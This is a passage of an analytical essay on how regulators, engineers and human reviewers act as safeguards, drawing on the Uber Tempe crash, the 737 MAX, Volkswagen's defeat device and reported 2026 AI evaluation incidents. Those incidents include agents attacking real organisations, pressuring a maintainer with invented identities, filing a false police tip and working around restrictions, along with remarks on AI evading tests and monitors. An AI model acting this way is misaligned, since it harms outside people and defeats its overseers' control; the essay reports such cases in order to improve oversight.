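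Waymo has a stake in the result, but outsiders can check much of it because federal rules require companies to report crashes. Its driving record so far is long enough to compare injuries, but barely long enough to compare deaths. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause about three in 270 million.

The effect of the DMV's order would be hard to measure too, because Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. A researcher who compared California with Arizona would see these rides fall to zero in both states and conclude that the order had no effect.

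OpenAI advocated licences for the most powerful AI models in 2023, but political opinion in the United States has since turned against such rules, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Licensing also suits cars better than AI models, because the DMV could identify the roads where the danger lay, while a general-purpose model may be dangerous in one conversation out of a million. Revoking a licence also does not remove existing copies of a model if the developer has published the files needed to run it.

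### What older safety rules achieved

Cars provide the best evidence that technology regulation saves lives. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency estimated that technologies such as seat belts and airbags saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Manufacturers would have fitted some of these without a rule, so regulation did not save all of those lives. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this in 2003, using differences in when American states passed seat belt laws. They found that the laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign of riskier driving.

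The United States plainly benefited from delaying approval of the sedative thalidomide. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States. Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. Peltzman later found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half, though other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused.

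Flying has become safer still. The statistician Arnold Barnett and colleagues estimate that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar and pilot training contributed along with regulation, and there is no unregulated airline industry for comparison. Regulators also certified the Boeing 737 MAX despite strict rules.

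These successes depended on conditions that AI meets only in part. Governments could count deaths, and accidents happened often enough for investigators to find common causes and see whether a remedy worked. Inspectors could examine a product and expect the next one off the line to behave the same way.

Driverless cars come close to meeting these conditions, although their software changes frequently. Hiring software is further from meeting them, because nobody can count the applicants it rejects unfairly unless employers keep the right records. General-purpose models are further still, because developers can't fully explain their behaviour and customers use the same model for thousands of purposes. But AI makers can record what a system did, replay a failure and correct every copy they control overnight, whereas car makers in the 1960s had to recall each vehicle to a garage.

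### Rare and catastrophic harm

None of these studies of technology rules measures an effect on rare or catastrophic harm from AI, and better data would not easily fill that gap. Suppose a rule halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 90 percent to 95 percent, so regulators would learn almost nothing from ten such years about whether the rule worked. Comparing countries would not help much either, because a disaster that began in one could harm them all.

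Aviation regulators deal with a milder form of this problem by studying near misses, which are far more common than crashes. The incident reports that California and New York require from AI developers could eventually be used in the same way. For instance, if fewer AI agents broke out of test environments over time, that would suggest developers were getting better at containing them. But near misses are informative only if they have the same causes as catastrophes. A system that waited to act until it was almost certain to succeed might cause no near misses beforehand.

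## Accidents and incidents in which the safeguards were tested

After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct what the reviewer, the engineers and the regulator each did, sometimes to a fraction of a second, and determine which of them could have prevented the harm.

### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the modified Volvo. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake, an arrangement known as human-on-the-loop oversight. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States but cannot punish anyone.

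Regulators were the first safeguard, and they did little. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company would not apply for a permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Arizona did not ask companies to show how they would keep a test safe. Federal regulators invited companies to publish a safety assessment but didn't require one.

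Uber's engineers then had to decide what the car should recognise and how readily it should brake. Their design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB findings quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

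The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before acting, because the engineers wanted to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. KQED reported that they had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

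These choices were defensible only if the operator behind the wheel was paying attention, and Uber had made that less likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, warned executives by email that the cars were often in accidents and that some operators lacked proper training.

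Vasquez had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the abstract of the NTSB report. She told investigators she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display and had not used either of her phones, Connecticut Public (2018) reported. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it, but the NTSB concluded she had been looking at the phone on and off throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact.

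Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The car was travelling at 43 miles per hour and was about 110 metres from Herzberg when its sensors first detected her, roughly twice the distance it needed to stop. A person would have seen her later, because it was dark and she wore dark clothes.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did among the contributing factors. A prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and only Vasquez was prosecuted. She was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she really did fail to pay attention.

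Any of the three safeguards could have saved Herzberg, but some more easily than others. If Arizona had demanded a safety plan, the plan might have exposed the braking problem, or Uber might have merely produced a document. Vasquez would have had to stay alert through many uneventful nights. The engineers needed only to make their system work alongside the braking system Volvo had already installed. When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's braking system on.

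Regulators now investigate much smaller crashes. In 2026, a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries, and both the NTSB and the federal road safety agency opened investigations.

### Pilots without the information they needed

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could not do their job as reviewers because Boeing had not told them about the system they were supposed to correct. Airline pilots otherwise seem like ideal reviewers, since they have years of training and full authority over the aircraft, and their own lives depend on the outcome.

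The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the aircraft was flying normally.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In December 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the failure of a single sensor would leave MCAS vulnerable. Boeing kept the design because it assumed pilots would deal with a fault. According to AirInsight (2020), a trade publication, Congress concluded that Boeing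 had inadequately addressed or simply dismissed its own staff's safety concerns about MCAS.

The company also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, without knowing that Boeing had made the software much more powerful.

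The FAA relied on Boeing employees to carry out many certification tasks on its behalf, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Some of these employees knew about the ten-second reaction but did not tell the agency. Delegation makes sense because the maker's engineers understand a new aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, but it leaves the regulator dependent on people whose employer wants the certificate. The FAA approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

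In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The pilots, who had never heard of MCAS, fought it for several minutes as it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and again relied on the pilots, reminding them of the existing procedure for a runaway tail control.

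Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed another 157 people, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts. Its pilots did cut the electric power to the tail, as the procedure required. But they were flying so fast that they could not move the tail with the manual wheel, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's accident report gave too little attention to the crew's mistakes, such as leaving the engines at high thrust. Those mistakes mattered, but a safeguard is weak if it works only when startled people perform a long sequence perfectly.

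The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to engineers' faulty technical assumptions, managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and leading Republicans disputed that the whole certification system was broken.

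The pilots had the least chance of preventing the crashes. The engineers could have connected MCAS to both sensors, which Boeing did before the aircraft returned to service. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. Prosecutors charged one person, the technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA, and a jury acquitted him. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge.

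Congress tightened the rules in 2020. Aircraft makers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and their employees have stronger whistleblower protection. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, and the NTSB again criticised both Boeing and the FAA. The reform was aimed at design failures and had not prevented this manufacturing failure.

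### Engineers who knew

Boeing's engineers arguably made an honest misjudgement about pilots, but Volkswagen's engineers had no such excuse. In 2006 they realised that their new diesel engine could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides within the company's budget and design, so they wrote software to evade the tests. McNamara and colleagues later used this as a case in their experiment.

Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 US plea agreement that some employees had raised objections at a meeting with a supervisor, who told them to carry on and not to get caught. These employees had already noticed the problem and judged it correctly, so more ethics training could have done little for them.

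The closest thing to a reviewer was the official laboratory test, in which a car follows a published schedule of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software could detect the test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not move. A regulator could have repeated the test any number of times without finding the violation, because the software was designed to pass it. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with this software in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

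Outsiders exposed the fraud almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show Europeans that diesel cars in America were clean. It paid West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three cars and drive them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, according to the results published in 2014. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

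The researchers could measure the pollution but, unlike California's air regulator, could not make Volkswagen explain it. Volkswagen offered a recall, but the recalled cars still failed when the regulator tested them. The regulator then refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, disobeying his supervisors, told the regulator that the cars behaved differently during tests. Two weeks later the company admitted that it had installed software to make them do so.

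Of these cases, this is the clearest example of safeguards strengthening one another. Independent measurements gave the regulator something to ask the company about, and the company had a reason to answer because the regulator could withhold approval. Once the regulator was asking the right questions, an employee who spoke up could expect someone to act on the information, which his colleagues in 2006 could not. American courts later sentenced one engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years.

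Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light almost nine years after the first objections. Barrett and colleagues estimated in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (2015) that the excess pollution would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. European researchers had known since at least 2011 that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but no authority investigated the software in response. The EU added road tests to its approval process in 2017.

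The method is clearly relevant to AI models that can tell when someone is testing them. But driving a car on an ordinary road is a cheap and safe way to get an accurate measurement. Evaluators of an AI agent have no equally safe option, because a realistic test may require giving the agent real access to the outside world.

### A test that reached real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem in July 2026 while measuring how well AI agents could solve a computer security challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and switched off some of the filters that developers build into their public models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what followed.

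AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 percent). In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

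The maintainer was a human in the loop, since no change could take effect without the maintainer's approval. But AISI had not appointed this reviewer, who did not know that a government test was under way. The maintainer also knew the project, had a personal interest in keeping it safe, and had no reason to hurry, which are advantages few official reviewers have. Programmers who approve 97 percent of their own agent's requests are in a very different position. Separately, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment.

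AISI's own safeguards caught the unsanctioned behaviour late. It began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

The evaluators also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models already trained to behave as people intend (alignment training). The evaluators were therefore relying on the developers' engineers. In some runs the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where the task did have one.

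AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases avoiding it depended on "human vigilance" instead of a technical barrier. It also can't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. That uncertainty affects how to judge the agents' intentions more than how to judge the safeguards, because a maintainer receives the same code whether or not the agent understood.

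AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring. Open access is no longer standard in its security tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). No regulator helped stop the incident. Because AISI is a government body, the incident suggests that moving a dangerous test from a company to the state does not make the test safe.

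### A false tip that nobody noticed

Anthropic took much longer to find a less serious incident of its own. On 18 July 2026, its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The model filled it in, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone in the area.

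The engineers had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). No person had to approve the submission.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The last safeguard was therefore an ordinary spam filter, which works without anyone's attention. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

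The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, models used a software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judges that the cases found so far had minimal impact. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

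The difference between three days and 81 probably reflects what the two organisations' monitors could detect more than how diligent the organisations were. AISI's agent used an anonymity network, which security software commonly flags. A completed web form looks like normal traffic, so someone has to read it to know that it is false.

No law clearly required Anthropic to report the tip sooner. California's 15-day deadline covers critical safety incidents, and a false message in a spam folder probably isn't one. A duty to report minor incidents would create work for everyone involved, but with such a duty the police would have learned of the tip before October, when the company told them.

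### Relying on one another

Three imperfect safeguards ought to be better than one. The psychologist James Reason compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. If a reviewer, an engineer and a regulator each catch 80 percent of dangerous faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8 percent of the faults get past all three.

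In these cases, however, people often relaxed one safeguard because they expected another to work.

| Case | Who took less care | What they counted on |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Uber's engineers | An attentive operator |
| Tempe | Arizona | Uber's own safety management |
| 737 MAX | Boeing's engineers | Pilots who would react within seconds |
| 737 MAX | The FAA | Boeing's staff to report problems |
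| Volkswagen | Regulators | Cars that behaved the same on the road |
| AISI | The evaluators | Developers' alignment training |

Three safeguards can be slightly worse than one if people apply each less carefully because the others exist. If each of the three then catches only 40 percent of dangerous faults, 21.6 percent get through. A single safeguard that still catches 80 percent lets through only 20 percent.

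Safeguards should stay in place, but none should be counted toward a system's safety until it has been tested. Boeing and Uber could both have found out that their human safeguard was weak before they depended on it. Boeing had a measurement of how slowly a pilot might react but assumed a faster reaction, and Uber had recordings of its operators but rarely watched them.

The safeguards that worked were independent of the ones that had failed. The West Virginia researchers took their own measurements instead of trusting the official test. The maintainer judged the code without knowing who had sent it or what safety training the sender had received. The FAA's delegates, by contrast, worked for the company they were checking, and the agency relied on them for much of its information about the aircraft.

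### What never reaches an accident report

These cases make human reviewers look worse than they are, because accidents lead to inquiries while successful interventions usually go unrecorded. Suppose reviewers at one airline catch 950 of 1,000 dangerous faults, and reviewers at another catch 50. The first airline has 50 accidents and the second has 950. Investigators who study only the accidents will find that the reviewer failed in every one at both airlines, so they cannot tell from those failures how much better the first airline's reviewers are.

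On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same 737 MAX and had the same fault. A third pilot happened to be travelling in the cockpit. The crew cut the power to the tail control, flew on manually and landed safely. Human oversight had worked, but the pilots' written report left out important details, and mechanics cleared the aircraft to fly the next morning. The public learned of the crew's success only because investigators were looking into the crash.

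Maintainers of public software reject bad changes every day, usually without anyone writing a report like AISI's 35-page one. There is even less of a record when an engineer talks a manager out of a dangerous feature, or when a regulator's questions lead a company to drop a product before applying for approval.

Some failures also go unrecorded. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 records of test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked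 suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious. The second search was far more thorough, but a model from the same family may share the blind spots of the models it checks.

Hindsight also distorts the record of engineers' warnings. Engineers on any large project ask thousands of questions like the one in the Boeing email about a single sensor, and most have a reassuring answer. The email looks damning now because we know what followed. To judge whether Boeing ignored warnings unusually often, we would need to see the other warnings its engineers gave.

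AISI's incident report avoids part of this problem because the institute examined all 122 runs, including the 112 in which nothing went wrong. The institute can therefore calculate how often incidents occurred in this test, though not how often they occur in ordinary use. Companies could do the same for their human safeguards by recording every change a reviewer rejects, whether or not an accident follows.
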